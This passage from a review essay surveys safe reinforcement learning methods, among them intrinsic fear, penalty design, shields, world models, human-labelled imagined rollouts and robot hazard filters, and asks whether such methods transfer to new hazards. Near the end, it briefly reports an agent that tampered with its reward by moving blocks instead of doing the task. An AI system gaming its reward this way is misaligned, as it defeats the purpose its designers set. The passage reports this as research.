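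Their remedy, intrinsic fear, adds a second network, the fear model, which estimates from a state the probability that a catastrophe is near. Whenever a catastrophe happens, the algorithm copies the last few states before it into a danger store and the episode's earlier states into a safe store. The fear radius is the number of states counted as dangerous. After every turn, the algorithm trains the fear model on a batch drawn half from each store, with dangerous states labelled 1 and safe ones labelled 0. The danger store keeps its examples, so the fear model continues to train on them even after the agent has become careful.

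The algorithm then subtracts the fear model's output from the target that Q-learning aims for:

target = r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − λF(s′)

Here F(s′) is the fear model's output for the next state, and the fear factor λ sets its weight. In Adventure Seeker, λ was 40 and the reward was at most 1 per turn. If the fear model gave the next state a 50% chance of leading to a catastrophe, the target dropped by 20, as much as the agent could earn in 20 turns at the very top. The fear model only lowers the value of approaching the edge and doesn't block any actions.

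Every agent with a fear model stopped falling within 14 runs of the game. Lipton and colleagues also replayed catastrophes to the ordinary agent more often, but this brought no improvement. They concluded that the agent needs a danger zone around the catastrophe, not just more replays of it. Peng and colleagues later had more success with a similar replay method in driving, but they replayed the human's correction as well as the mistake.

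The size of the danger zone, or fear radius, made a large difference in Cart-Pole, where an agent moves a cart back and forth to keep a pole upright. With a short fear radius, some agents survived for millions of steps while others kept failing. In the failing runs, the fear model predicted danger only in the last five moves, when the agent could no longer save the pole. Lipton and colleagues therefore used a radius of 20. One-step filters also failed on the half-cheetah robot because they often acted too late, when no move could keep it within its limits.

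Lipton and colleagues tested agents with a fear model in three Atari games, counting each lost life as a catastrophe. These agents earned more reward than ordinary ones in all three games. In Freeway, where a chicken has to cross a busy road, the ordinary agent never scored. The agents with a fear model also lost fewer lives in Asteroids, but in Seaquest they lost about as many as ordinary agents, perhaps because they had found a way to trade lives for points.

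Lipton and colleagues also proved a limit on how much reward an agent can lose because of the fear. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the best policy enters the danger zone with a probability of at most ε. An agent with an accurate fear model then loses at most λε of its average reward per turn. With λ at 40 and ε at 0.001, the loss is at most 0.04. With ε at 0.03, the limit is 1.2, which is more than the largest possible reward and so guarantees nothing. The theorem is therefore little use to the barber, who can't give a close shave without going near the skin. It also doesn't limit how many catastrophes the agent will cause.

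Intrinsic fear needs real catastrophes to fill its danger store, so it can't prevent the first ones. Lipton and colleagues tested their agents in the games they had trained on, so the tests didn't measure near or far transfer.

In *Avoiding Death through Fear Intrinsic Conditioning*, Sanchez, Sahin and colleagues (2025) tried to produce fear without any deaths. They trained a network on 38 short recordings of an approach to danger and 38 of harmless movement. The agent then received a negative reward whenever its last few steps resembled the dangerous recordings closely enough. In their test world, death ended the episode but carried no penalty of its own.

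Agents with a low threshold for fear survived for 129 of a possible 150 steps on average, and those with a middling threshold survived for 135, compared with 115 for an agent without fear. But they hardly ever reached the goal, and the average reward stayed close to zero at every threshold. With an older version of the method, which compared single images instead of short sequences, the agent died after 61 steps on average, because it received a small penalty at every step and so did best by ending the episode early. These tests also took place in the training environment.

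### Raising the penalty

A simpler way to make an agent avoid harm is to increase the penalty for it. In *Shielded Reinforcement Learning for Hybrid Systems*, Brorholt, Jensen and colleagues (2023) trained unfiltered agents on five control tasks, including following another car and running an industrial oil pump, with a penalty of 0, 10, 100 or 1,000 for a safety violation. They repeated the training ten times at each setting and evaluated each trained agent in 1,000 runs. Higher penalties improved safety but did not guarantee it. The agents with low penalties performed best on the tasks themselves but broke the safety rules.

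One task, in which the agent must keep a ball bouncing for two minutes by hitting it downwards, helps to explain why. Each hit carries a penalty of 1. If the penalty for losing the ball is D, skipping a hit is worthwhile whenever it raises the chance of losing the ball by less than roughly 1/D. With D at 10, the agent should accept an increase in risk of almost 10 percentage points to skip one hit, and with D at 1,000, almost 0.1 percentage points. No finite penalty reduces this to zero. An agent that learns from a limited number of runs may also misjudge a risk of one in a thousand.

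A good score can hide these risks. If reaching the goal earns 1 and falling into lava earns −1, a policy that falls in one time in twenty still averages 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.90. Pranger and Könighofer used these rewards on their slippery ground, so their unfiltered agent could score reasonably well and still keep falling throughout training. In a second grid, where an opponent could catch the agent, the unfiltered agent never learned an effective way to escape, and its captures rose steadily until training ended.

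Some of the falls during training may have come from exploration, which an engineer can switch off afterwards, but that doesn't always make an agent safe. In *Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs* (2025), unfiltered agents still reached unsafe states after training in all but one environment.

Harm can also make an agent too cautious. *Explainably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes an agent that had to cross a frozen lake without falling through holes in the ice. Its rewards were again 1 for the goal and −1 for a fall, and it used the same learning algorithm as Pranger and Könighofer's unfiltered agents. The agent stayed in the safe area near the start and failed to learn the task.

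Brennan, Lo and Zhao (2026), in *Alignment by Socialization*, use a formal model to show why experience alone doesn't remove the last bit of risk. Their agent chooses between completing a task and obeying a rule, and it bases the probability of each choice on how often its environment has rewarded that choice. Suppose it starts with no preference and then sees n situations, all of which reward obedience. It still breaks the rule with probability

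1 / (n + 2)

After 98 such situations, the probability of a violation in the next one is 1%. The agent then has a 50% chance of getting through the next 99 without a violation, even though it keeps learning from each of them. A built-in prohibition removes this risk, but it also prevents the agent from learning from experience that the rule was a mistake.

The model describes an idealised agent that counts every outcome and forgets none. Brennan and colleagues also analysed agents with limited memory, which lost what they had learned more easily when later training rewarded only the task.

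### Familiar lava on unfamiliar maps

All these agents were tested in the same environments they had trained in. *Generalizing from a few environments in safety-critical reinforcement learning* (Kenton, Filos and colleagues, 2019) instead tested whether an agent that had encountered lava in training would avoid it on a new map. This is near transfer, because the hazard, the goal and the effect of each move stayed the same.

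Each map was a five-by-five grid with one lava square and one goal. The agent received 1 for reaching the goal, −1 for stepping into the lava and 0 if it ran out of time after fifty moves. Kenton and colleagues treated running out of time as an acceptable failure and stepping into the lava as a catastrophe. In one version the agent could see the whole map, while in a harder one it uncovered the map as it moved. At test time it had one attempt at each new map and could not learn from it.

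Ordinary DQN agents trained on 1,000 maps still walked into lava on new ones. This could happen even when agents performed perfectly on their training maps. An agent can succeed on familiar maps by remembering which moves worked on each one, and those memories may not help when the lava is somewhere else.

Kenton and colleagues then tried an ensemble of nine networks, each trained separately from a different random starting point. The agent took the action with the highest average value across the nine. In one example, the lava was to the agent's left and one network gave "left" the highest value, but the average was highest for a safe move. Networks that agree on familiar maps often make different mistakes on new ones, so averaging can cancel out some of the errors. If each network made a fatal choice 10% of the time and their mistakes were independent, a majority would be wrong only 0.09%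 of the time. The actual benefit is smaller because networks trained on the same maps make some of the same mistakes.

They also trained a Blocker. Saunders and colleagues had trained theirs to imitate a human's decisions, but this one learned from catastrophes that had happened. The researchers labeled every action from training by whether it had led straight into lava, then trained a classifier on this data. On a new map, the classifier estimated how likely the agent's preferred action was to be catastrophic. If the estimate was too high, the classifier checked the agent's next choice, and the episode ended if no action passed.

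Both methods significantly reduced catastrophes, including when the agents had trained on very few maps. But with more than 100 training maps, agents that used the Blocker solved fewer new maps than ordinary agents did, probably because it blocked too many safe moves. The experiment shows that data about real harm can produce a useful filter for new maps, but not that the agent itself had learned to avoid lava, since the Blocker was still checking its actions.

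### When the mistake comes before the harm

The same researchers found much less improvement in CoinRun, a game in which the agent runs and jumps past obstacles to reach a coin. They removed every obstacle except lava and trained agents on 10, 25, 50 or 200 levels. An ensemble of five agents fell into lava on new levels about as often as a single agent. The ensemble did slightly better with 10 training levels, but the improvement wasn't significant overall. Agents trained with dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training, did worse than the ordinary agent. The CoinRun experiments didn't include a Blocker.

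Kenton and colleagues suspect that timing explains the difference. On the small grids, the agent entered the lava one step after its mistake. In CoinRun, it landed in the lava several steps after a bad jump and couldn't change course in mid-air, so it had to recognise the danger before jumping. A Blocker that recognises only the last step before a catastrophe would act too late there.

The rewards may have contributed too. On the small grids, running out of time was better than dying. In CoinRun, both carried a 5-point penalty, so the agent had less reason to hold back when it was unsure of a jump. An experiment that changed only the delay or only the rewards could separate these explanations.

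The ensemble was more useful for warning of catastrophes. Kenton and colleagues predicted whether a catastrophe was coming from the average and standard deviation of the five agents' value estimates. The standard deviation measures how much the agents disagreed. Including it improved the predictions when the agents had trained on only 10 levels and the catastrophe was one step away. It helped less when predicting ten steps ahead or when the agents had trained on more levels. A warning one step before a catastrophe would give a human overseer little time to help.

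### When the same action has a new effect

On Kenton and colleagues' maps, a step left always moved the agent one square left. An agent that moves to a new car or a new patient may find that a familiar action has a different effect. Kwon, Lamp and Feng (2026), in *Safety Generalization Under Distribution Shift in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, studied this problem with simulated diabetes patients. Their agents recommended insulin doses and meals, and they used eight algorithms designed to limit harm. These algorithms aim for the highest return that keeps the total cost of unsafe outcomes within a limit d:

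maximise E[Σ γᵗrₜ], subject to E[Σ γᵗcₜ] ≤ d

Here rₜ is the reward at step t, cₜ is the safety cost, and E is the average over many episodes. Some of these algorithms adjust the penalty for harm during training until the agent stays within the limit, so the designer doesn't have to guess the right penalty.

Agents that stayed within their limits on the training patients often broke them on new ones. A dose of insulin that suits one patient may be dangerous for another, because patients differ in how strongly they respond to it, and the agent can't observe this directly. The agents had encountered this kind of harm in training, so this also tested near transfer.

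Kwon and colleagues then added a filter without retraining the agents. The filter used a learned model, adjusted to each patient's history, to predict blood sugar after each likely recommendation, and it steered the agent away from those that looked dangerous. For two of the strongest algorithms, the time patients spent in the healthy range rose by 13–14%, so the filter still helped agents that had experienced harm in training.

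An agent could also be more careful in unfamiliar conditions. Kahn, Villaflor and colleagues (2017), in *Uncertainty-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Collision Avoidance*, tried this with a flying robot and a small car, both of which learned about collisions by having them. Each robot used several neural networks to estimate the chance of a crash, and it raised its estimate when the networks disagreed. The penalty for a predicted crash grew with the square of the speed, so the robots moved slowly in unfamiliar surroundings and their early collisions tended to be gentle. They had substantially fewer dangerous collisions in training and still learned the task. The method depends on the harm having a mild form, which hitting a wall does but falling off a high ledge doesn't.

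*Cautious Adaptation For Reinforcement Learning in Safety-Critical Settings* (Zhang, Cheung and colleagues, 2020) introduces CARL, a method that first trains an agent in a variety of settings where catastrophes are allowed to happen, such as simulators. The agent learns a group of models that predict what each action will do and whether it will lead to a catastrophe. The training settings differ in ways the agent can't observe directly, such as a car's width, so the models also capture how much an action's outcome can vary.

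The agent then enters a new setting where catastrophes matter. It predicts the results of many possible plans and gives each plan a score:

score = R − λg

R is the predicted reward and λ sets how cautious the agent is. At each step of the plan, some share of the agent's models predicts a catastrophe, and g is the sum of these shares. If three models in ten predict a crash at one step and one in ten at the next, g is 0.4. The agent carries out the first action of the best plan, then plans again. It also updates its models as it learns what its actions do in the new setting.

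Zhang and colleagues tested CARL on four tasks. The table gives the hardest test in each, with lengths and sizes in the simulators' own units.

| Task | Training conditions | Hardest test | Result with CARL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balancing a pole on a cart | Pole length 0.4 to 0.8 | 2.5 | Failed in nearly every episode, but lasted longer than other methods |
| Driving round a corner | Car width 0.05 to 0.1 | 0.2 | The only method to complete the turn |
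| Running with a disabled joint | Other joints disabled | Front foot disabled | Fewest catastrophes and highest reward |
| Rotating two balls in a robotic hand | Ball size 0.026 to 0.027 | 0.029 | Fewest dropped balls |

The most informative comparison agent had the same kind of training and kept learning in the new setting, but always chose the plan with the highest predicted reward. It did well in familiar conditions, but as the car became wider, its rewards fell and its collisions increased. At the greatest width, it hit the edge of the road in nearly every episode. CARL drove more slowly, took wider turns, and sometimes backed up before completing the corner. These differences in driving also appeared when Zhang and colleagues ran the same trained models with and without caution. Much of the benefit therefore came from how CARL used its predictions when it was unsure, not from better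 knowledge of the danger.

The type of caution also mattered. A second version of CARL ignored predicted catastrophes and judged each plan by the worst half of its predicted rewards. It dropped the balls more often than the agent with no caution. When a front foot was disabled, its reward was about 750, compared with about 1,400 for the version that predicted catastrophes directly.

The tests went well beyond the training conditions, but they measured only near transfer. The agent had already encountered the same kinds of catastrophe in training, such as dropping a ball or touching the edge of the road, and the new settings changed only how easily these catastrophes could happen. Even near transfer had a limit, and the agent couldn't keep a pole upright when it was three times longer than any in training, despite having experienced falling poles many times.

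### The comparison that is missing

A search of work published up to early December 2026 found no experiment that trains one group of agents on vetoes and another on consequences, then tests both on a kind of hazard neither group has met. The closest is the driving study by Ferlez and colleagues described earlier. The agent trained without a filter still had fewer collisions after the researchers moved the pedestrians, but this was only near transfer. More recent tests tend to make familiar hazards harder to avoid. For example, *Adaptive Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning under Hidden-Parameter Dynamics Shifts* (2025) changes the physical properties of the environment and adds more obstacles.

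Without such an experiment, it isn't safe to assume that agents that experience harm would do better at far transfer. Suppose two model-free agents have learned to avoid red lava squares, one by falling in and the other by being penalized for blocked attempts. Both then face a grid with deep blue water. Neither has any data about water, and knowing exactly how bad lava is doesn't help.

Experiencing harm could give an agent an advantage over a blocked one if old and new hazards share something that appears only after the mistake. An agent that has fallen off many kinds of ledge might learn that losing its footing is dangerous, which would also apply to a staircase or an open hatch. An agent blocked by a perfect filter would never lose its footing, so it would have no examples to learn from.

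A fair experiment would give the blocked agents and the agents that learn from consequences the same task, the same number of training steps and the same hazards. It would also need a third group that met no hazards in training, to show how many of the new dangers agents would avoid anyway. The researchers would have to freeze the policies before the test and count completed tasks as well as catastrophes. If a harm is unacceptable even once, the group that learns from consequences would have to train in a simulator.

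## Learning from simulated and imagined harm

Pilots practise engine failures in a flight simulator, where a crash harms nobody. An agent can learn from simulated disasters in the same way if someone has built a simulator of its task. If not, the agent can learn a world model from its own experience and practise in that model. Researchers call a sequence of steps in such a model an imagined rollout.

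The agent first records real steps, each made up of a state, an action and the state that followed. It uses these steps to train the world model, a neural network that predicts the next state from the current state and action. Starting from a recorded state, the agent picks an action, uses the model to predict the next state, picks another action from there, and so on. A rule or a second network labels each predicted state as safe or unsafe. The learning algorithm then trains the policy on these imagined steps much as if they had happened, so actions that lead to unsafe states lose value.

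At the ledge in the earlier example, a good world model would predict that "cut" takes the robot over the edge. The value of "cut" would then drop to about −100 without the robot actually falling. The agent would also learn from the imagined fall what the filter was preventing, which it wouldn't learn from a penalty for blocked attempts. This depends on the model predicting the fall correctly, which is hard if the robot has never gone over the ledge.

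### A penalty large enough to rule out a crash

In *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future*, Thomas, Luo and Ma (2022) worked out how large the penalty for an imagined disaster has to be. They call a state irrecoverable if no action can prevent a violation, as when a car is going too fast to stop before it reaches a pedestrian. The engineer has to list the unsafe states, such as collisions, but the agent finds the irrecoverable ones by looking ahead, since they depend on things like the car's brakes. The method assumes that a violation follows within H steps of entering any irrecoverable state.

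In the version of the task used for training, an agent that reaches an unsafe state stays there forever and receives a reward of −C at every step. If rewards normally lie between r_min and r_max, the best policy never takes a fatal action as long as

C > (r_max − r_min) / γ^H − r_max

The formula comes from comparing the best possible result of a fatal action with the worst possible result of a safe one. A fatal action earns at most r_max per step for H steps and then −C per step forever, while a safe action earns at least r_min per step forever. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1, γ is 0.99 and H is 10. The agent can collect at most 9.56 in discounted reward before the crash, and C must be above 0.106. The penalty applies at every later step, so its discounted total at the moment of the crash is about 10.6. If the crash could come as much as 100 steps after the mistake, C would have to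 be above 1.73, for a total of about 173. A longer delay gives the agent more time to collect rewards first and shrinks the discounted value of the penalty.

In the earlier bouncing-ball task, no finite penalty could remove the risk entirely. A finite penalty is enough here because Thomas and colleagues assume that each action has one fixed result, so a fatal action is always fatal. They outline an extension to tasks involving chance, but it only keeps the agent to actions below a chosen level of risk.

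The agent doesn't know the true effects of its actions, so Thomas and colleagues prove a further result for a model that predicts a set of possible next states. They call the model calibrated if the set always contains the true next state. The agent values each action by the worst state in its set. If at least one action has a value of r_min / (1 − γ) or more, which is 0 in the example above, then the action with the highest value is safe. Far from the recorded data, a calibrated model must predict a very wide set. Often no action will reach the threshold there, so the theorem gives no guarantee.

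The tested algorithm, SMBPO, is less cautious than the theorem requires. It trains several networks and averages over their predictions, because planning for the worst prediction seemed to limit exploration. Each rollout starts from a real recorded state and lasts 10 steps, and imagined steps make up 90% of the policy's training data. Rollouts must be long enough to reach the crash, but they are kept short because the network's errors feed into its later predictions. If each step made an error 10% larger, an error of 1 cm would grow to 2.6 cm after 10 steps and to more than a metre after 50.

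Thomas and colleagues trained four simulated robots to run forwards without falling over or, for one robot, without hitting its head on the ground. SMBPO earned at least as much reward as four safety methods without a world model, with far fewer violations. The paper plots these results as curves and doesn't give totals. Higher values of C reduced violations further but slowed learning. The robots still fell during training, and their first data came from random actions, so the model almost certainly had real falls to learn from.

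### Blocking an action because of a predicted future

A world model can also filter an agent's actions. *Do Androids Dream of Electric Fences?* (He, León and Belardinelli, 2021) introduced a method called latent shielding, in which the world model compresses each observation into a short list of numbers, called a latent state, and predicts how those numbers will change. Another network estimates whether each latent state breaks the safety rule. Before the agent acts, the filter simulates several futures and blocks the action if too many contain a violation. The agent also practises inside the model and receives a penalty for both real violations and blocked attempts.

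He and colleagues compared this filter with no filter and with one that looked ahead using the task's true simulator. In the grid tasks, the agent had to reach targets without entering red squares. In the driving task, it had to stop close to a cliff edge, and half the time the controls repeated the previous action.

| Task | Violations | Latent shield | No shield | Shield using the true simulator |
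|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed grid | Per test episode | 0.30 | 2.25 | 0 |
| Fixed grid | Total in training | 1,262 | 2,306 | 0 |
| Randomly generated grids | Per test episode | 4.50 | 33.7 | 0 |
| Randomly generated grids | Total in training | 14,018 | 15,309 | 0 |
| Driving with sticking controls | Per test episode | 0.18 | 0.54 | 0.22 |
| Driving with sticking controls | Total in training | 92 | 158 | 80 |

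On both kinds of grid, the latent shield reduced test violations about sevenfold. It helped much less during training, when it prevented only 8% of violations on the generated grids. He and his colleagues kept the shield off at first, because an untrained model may label every state as unsafe and stop the agent from exploring. Even once it was on, the shield could learn to recognise violations only from examples. They call visiting unsafe states in training "a necessary sacrifice" unless the model can be trained beforehand. The shield stayed on during the tests, so the results don't show what the policy itself had learned.

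*SafeDreamer* (Huang, Ji and colleagues, 2023) got much closer to zero harm by the end of training. Its world model predicts a safety cost as well as a reward, and one version trains its policy on imagined rollouts of 15 steps. A separate network, the cost critic, estimates costs beyond the end of the rollout. On five tasks in which a robot moves among obstacles using only camera images, this version had 94.3% lower costs than LAMBDA, an earlier world-model method, at a similar reward. But the world model learned to predict costs from those the agent had incurred in the environment.

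Their comparisons also show that an accurate model is not enough for safety. Another method planned with the true simulator but had no cost critic, and it still struggled to stay safe among moving obstacles. Huang and colleagues blame its limited planning distance, since a plan can look safe through its last step and still leave the robot unable to avoid a collision.

### When the data contain no catastrophe

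These agents all had real violations to learn from. If a perfect filter had protected them from the start, their world models would have had no examples of catastrophe. A model trained that way might fail to predict what a blocked action would lead to. Separately, whatever evaluates its predictions might fail to recognise the result as harmful.

Blocking an agent from unsafe states may make its predictions worse. He and colleagues gave three trained world models the same starting image and the same ten actions, then compared the images they predicted. The latent-shield agent's model was the most accurate. He and colleagues suggest that the agent protected by the true simulator had trouble representing unsafe states because it had never entered one. They also suggest that learning to label violations may have made the latent-shield agent's model focus more on them. They compared only one sequence,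 by eye, so this is weak evidence for either explanation.

A filter can also put false examples into the data. If it replaces an action but the data still records the one the agent proposed, the world model will learn that "cut" takes the robot safely round the ledge. The latent-shielding algorithm, as written, has this problem because it stores the agent's proposed action with the image that followed the shield's substitute action. The actual code may differ.

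Knowledge that a result is harmful can more easily come from elsewhere. In the work by Thomas and colleagues, an engineer writes down which states are unsafe, and this rule applies even to imagined states that no robot has reached. But someone has to think of every unsafe state, and many harms are easier for a person to recognise than to define.

### Labels for behaviour that never happened

*Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior* (Reddy, Dragan and colleagues, 2019) introduces ReQueST, a method that learns from a person's judgements of imagined behaviour. ReQueST trains a world model and uses it to generate sequences of behaviour. A user labels each step as good, unsafe or neutral, and a reward model made up of several networks learns to predict the labels. An agent then uses both models to plan.

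Most random behaviour is uninformative, so ReQueST searches for sequences that are worth a person's time. It looks for sequences on which the networks disagree, sequences unlike any labelled before, and those with the highest and lowest predicted rewards. High predicted rewards can reveal behaviour that the reward model wrongly approves of, and low ones add examples of danger. In each case, the search maximises

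J(τ) + λ log p(τ)

Here τ is the sequence, J measures how useful a label for it would be, and p is its probability under the world model. The number λ sets how realistic the sequence has to be.

In one experiment, an agent had to reach a goal in the lower left of a square and avoid a trap in the upper right. It started near the goal during training, so it rarely went near the trap, but it started near the trap during testing. The ReQueST reward model correctly classified every unsafe state, and its agent never entered the trap. Agents whose labels covered only real behaviour hadn't learned about any unsafe states, and they failed 75% of the time.

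The agent had no labelled real experience of the trap, but the user had labelled imagined examples of it. These were easy to produce because each state was a position in the square. With λ at 0, ReQueST could show the user any position, whether or not the agent could reach it. In a racing game with images as states, the method worked best when it showed only sequences that were possible under the world model, since a person may not be able to judge an unrealistic image. The experiments also used programs with access to the correct labels as users, and the world model was trained on random exploration, which may itself enter unsafe states.

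*Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments using Human Feedback* (Rahtz, Varma and colleagues, 2022) removed several of these conveniences. Its agent collected apples in a three-dimensional arena with no walls, where it could fall off the edge. Twenty people spent 160 hours exploring the arena while trying to avoid falls, and the world model learned from about ten million frames of their play. In two rounds of labelling, which took another 10 hours, people watched short videos generated by the world model and drew a curve of how good each moment was. The curve went below zero whenever the agent came close to the edge.

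An ordinary agent that learned by trial and error fell more than 900 times before it learned not to. ReQueST had 3 to 20 times fewer falls in training, and all of them were mistakes by the people exploring. Its agent collected two of the three apples on average, while the ordinary agent collected all three.

Rahtz and colleagues then ran the most direct test of whether a world model needs examples of harm. They deleted every recording that contained a fall, trained a new world model, and collected new labels on its videos. The resulting agent was not significantly less safe.

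The likely reason is that the agent never needed to predict a fall. The explorers had often come close to the edge, so the model could predict an approach to it, and the labellers had marked such approaches as bad. An agent can learn from such data to stay away from the edge even if its model can't predict what happens beyond it. That agent would pass a filter-off test but might fail a test of predicting the harm.

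A filter that acts early would remove these near misses as well. If it stops a car several metres from every pedestrian, the world model will learn little about what happens at shorter distances. Some harms also give no warning. Rahtz and colleagues describe a robot holding a porcelain cup high above a stone floor, where opening the gripper turns a safe state into an unsafe one almost at once. They suggest training the model on dropped plastic cups, in the hope that it will generalise.

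In a second arena, the distance between two blocks set the reward that the agent received, so moving them counted as tampering. The ordinary agent learned from real violations to push the blocks apart, which kept its reward high, and it barely did the task. Only ReQueST could do the task, because its agent planned with a reward model based on human judgement instead of the reward it could tamper with.

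Other researchers have combined a world model with a Blocker. In 2019, Prakash and colleagues did this in grid worlds to reduce the time a person spends supervising. MBHI, a method from 2021, trains several Blockers to imitate a human's decisions and applies them to an imagined rollout of each proposed action. If the rollout reaches a state that the human would have blocked, MBHI blocks the action and plans a safer one. This could help with mistakes that come well before the harm, such as a bad jump in CoinRun. But the Blockers must still predict the human's decisions in imagined states unlike any the human saw.

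### Avoiding what the model doesn't know

Some filters keep the agent away from anything their model can't predict. *Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning* (Eisele, Frauenknecht and colleagues, 2026) describes one. "Dyna-style" means that the agent learns from steps generated by a model. The method needs a definition of failure and some initial data, and it trains the filter entirely inside the world model. The filter gets a reward of 1 for each step that is both safe and well predicted. A simulated run ends with a large penalty if the agent fails or if the networks that make up the model disagree too much, so the filter treats an uncertain prediction exactly like a failure.

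The agent then acts in the environment with this filter on, and each new filter can allow a little more as the model improves. On a version of the pole-balancing task where the cart must also reach a distant goal, the agent failed at most once in each of ten training runs. Each of the three alternative methods failed at least 100 times as often, both on that task and on a walking task. But the method's performance soon stopped improving on the walking task, and Eisele and colleagues suspect that it expands the known region too slowly when a state has many dimensions.

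A robot trained this way might never learn what lies beyond the ledge. It would avoid the ledge because its model's predictions there were uncertain, and it would avoid a safe shortcut it had never tried for the same reason.

### Collisions made on purpose

In two recent robotics projects, researchers deliberately caused harm, mostly in simulators, to collect examples of it. Both use large networks that turn camera images and a written instruction into robot movements.

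*SafeDojo* (2026) adapts Wan 2.2, a general video-generating model, to predict what a robot's camera will see. For each group of four tasks, the training data include 750 simulated attempts with a collision and 750 without. A small network learns from these attempts to predict how likely a planned movement is to hit an obstacle. The policy then makes batches of 16 imagined attempts at a task, and training favours those with more progress and less predicted contact. The finished policy runs without a filter.

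The researchers trained on layouts with obstacles near the target object and also tested on new layouts with obstacles further away, in the robot's path. They compared SafeDojo with the policy it started from and with SafeVLA, which learns without a world model.

| Policy | Completed without a collision, training layouts | Completed without a collision, new layouts |
|---|---|---|
| Starting policy | 39.0% | 43.4% |
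| SafeVLA | 45.0% | 49.5% |
| SafeDojo | 53.3% | 49.6% |

SafeDojo improved on the starting policy by 14 percentage points on the training layouts but only 6 on new ones, while SafeVLA gained 6 points on both. The world model's extra benefit therefore almost disappeared when the obstacles moved. On a real robot, SafeDojo completed 70% of its attempts without a collision, the best result of any method tested, even though its training included no collisions by that robot. This result is less certain because there were few trials.

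One of the project's smaller experiments tested how much the imagined future helped the collision network recognise danger. The network normally receives the current situation and the planned movement as inputs. When it received only the predicted future, collision-free success on one task fell from 48% to 36%. Adding the predicted future to the usual inputs raised success only to 50%. The world model was still useful for practice, but the network could predict most collisions from the current situation and planned movement alone.

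*WAtcher* (Shan, Ma and colleagues, 2026) instead trains a filter that checks each short series of movements before the robot makes it. The robot's own video model predicts the outcome, and if the filter rates the risk as too high, the robot retreats and tries again. To collect training examples, the researchers altered expert movements so that the robot would, for instance, press into a table, drop an object or move a knife towards a person's hand. They carried out each altered movement, mostly in simulation, and labelled it by what happened. About 7,400 of the roughly 25,000 labelled examples are hazardous.

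In new scenes from the training tasks, the filter cut hazardous attempts from 27.0% to 10.8% without reducing success. On a real robot arm, in situations staged to be dangerous, it cut them from 43 in 60 to 6 in 60. The policy doesn't change, so everything learned about harm is in the filter, and without it the robot would be as dangerous as before.

### How a wrong model produces false confidence

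A small error in a world model can have a large effect, because the agent searches for the actions with the best predicted results. Suppose every way for the robot at the ledge to cut across ends in a fall, but its model has a 1% chance of mistakenly predicting that any given one is a safe crossing worth +50. If the errors are independent and the robot considers ten such plans, there is about a 10% chance that at least one looks safe. A more thorough search, covering 100 plans, raises the chance to 63%. Since +50 beats the +5 for going round, the robot will choose a plan that looks safe, and it will fall.

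ReQueST guards against one version of this problem by showing a person the behaviour with the highest predicted reward. If the reward model has wrongly given a high reward to something dangerous, the person can correct it before the agent is released. But the person sees only the world model's prediction. If an imagined video shows the robot gliding across a gap, the person may reasonably label it as safe, even though the real robot would fall.

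Measuring disagreement between networks helps when they make different mistakes. If they have all learned from the same flat floor, they may all predict that the floor continues past the ledge. The networks made this kind of shared mistake in Cao and Bansal's test with the slippery region. Eisele and colleagues therefore note that their filter's safety carries over to the real environment only if the model is accurate wherever its estimated uncertainty is low.

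A policy can also meet a safety limit inside the model without being safe outside it. On one task, the chosen *SafeDojo* policy had an average predicted cost of 0.10, well within its limit of 0.20. Yet it completed the task in 74% of test episodes, and in only 58% without a collision, so at least 16% of episodes included a collision. The predicted cost averages only the riskiest steps, so it isn't directly comparable with a collision rate, but meeting the limit didn't mean that collisions were rare.

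### Were the hazards new?

Most of these methods have been tested on the hazards they were trained to avoid.

| Method | Source of knowledge about harm | Test conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Thomas and colleagues | An engineer's definition and falls in training | The training tasks |
| He and colleagues | Violations in training | Fixed and randomly generated grids |
| Huang and colleagues | Costs incurred in training | The training tasks |
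| Reddy and colleagues | Labels on imagined behaviour | A new starting point beside a trap |
| Rahtz and colleagues | Curves drawn for imagined videos | The same arenas with new positions and colours |
| Eisele and colleagues | A definition of failure and a measure of uncertainty | The training tasks |
| *SafeDojo* | Simulated collisions | Obstacles in new places |
| Shan and colleagues | Hazards staged in simulators and on a real robot | New scenes from the training tasks |

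The tests with new layouts, positions or scenes measure near transfer. In every test in the table, someone had defined, labelled or demonstrated the kind of harm beforehand. The trap in ReQueST comes closest to being an exception, since the agent had never needed to visit it, but a user had labelled it unsafe.

World models could still help with far transfer if they learned general facts about how things move. A model trained on many examples of falling plastic cups might predict that a glass jug will fall too. The agent would then need to learn that a broken jug is bad, which it could do from a model trained on a large amount of text and images.

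Shan and colleagues tested how well such general knowledge works without any special training. They wrote 300 questions asking whether a planned movement would be hazardous, and their filter got 94.2% right. Two general-purpose models, OpenAI's GPT-6-Astra and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, got 72.5% and 63.3%. The filter had trained on the same types of hazard and received predicted images, whereas the general models had no examples and had to work out the robot's path from a list of numbers. The general models may therefore have been able to recognize that a knife should not touch a hand, but unable to predict that the planned movement would bring the two together.

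## What is gained by giving reasons with the verdict

In the earlier ledge example, a veto left the robot unsure whether it would have fallen or knocked stones onto people below. Adding "there are people underneath" would settle that. Verdicts on language models are ambiguous too. When a person picks the better of two answers, the choice can fit several unrelated or even conflicting reasons, as *Beyond Preferences* (2026) points out.

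### Explanations in a game of odd one out

In *Tell me why! Explanations support learning relational and causal structure*, Lampinen, Roy and colleagues (2021) placed an agent in a simulated room with four objects and rewarded it for picking the odd one out. That object might be the only green one but share each of its other features with another object. During training, a program described the objects as the agent faced them and, after each choice, stated which features made the choice right or wrong.

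The agent had to predict these explanations as a second task alongside choosing an object. Because it did not receive them as input, it didn't need them when the researchers tested it. Agents trained this way solved the task more than 90% of the time. Agents trained on reward alone partly learned a two-dimensional version of the task but did little better than chance in a three-dimensional one.

A second experiment is closer to the problem with vetoes. During training, the correct object was unique in colour, shape and texture, so an agent could earn every reward by looking at any one of these features. In the test, one object was unique in colour, another in shape and a third in texture. Agents trained without explanations mostly chose by colour, the easiest feature to learn. Agents whose explanations had mentioned only one feature chose by that feature in more than 85% of cases. The rewards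 favoured none of the three, so the explanations determined which feature these agents used.

The driving filter described earlier similarly left it unclear whether an obstacle's centre or its edge mattered. An explanation that mentioned the edge could have settled this if the agent could perceive an obstacle's size. But the agents in the game adopted whichever feature the explanations named, and their rewards could not have corrected them, so a mistaken explanation would probably have misled them just as effectively.

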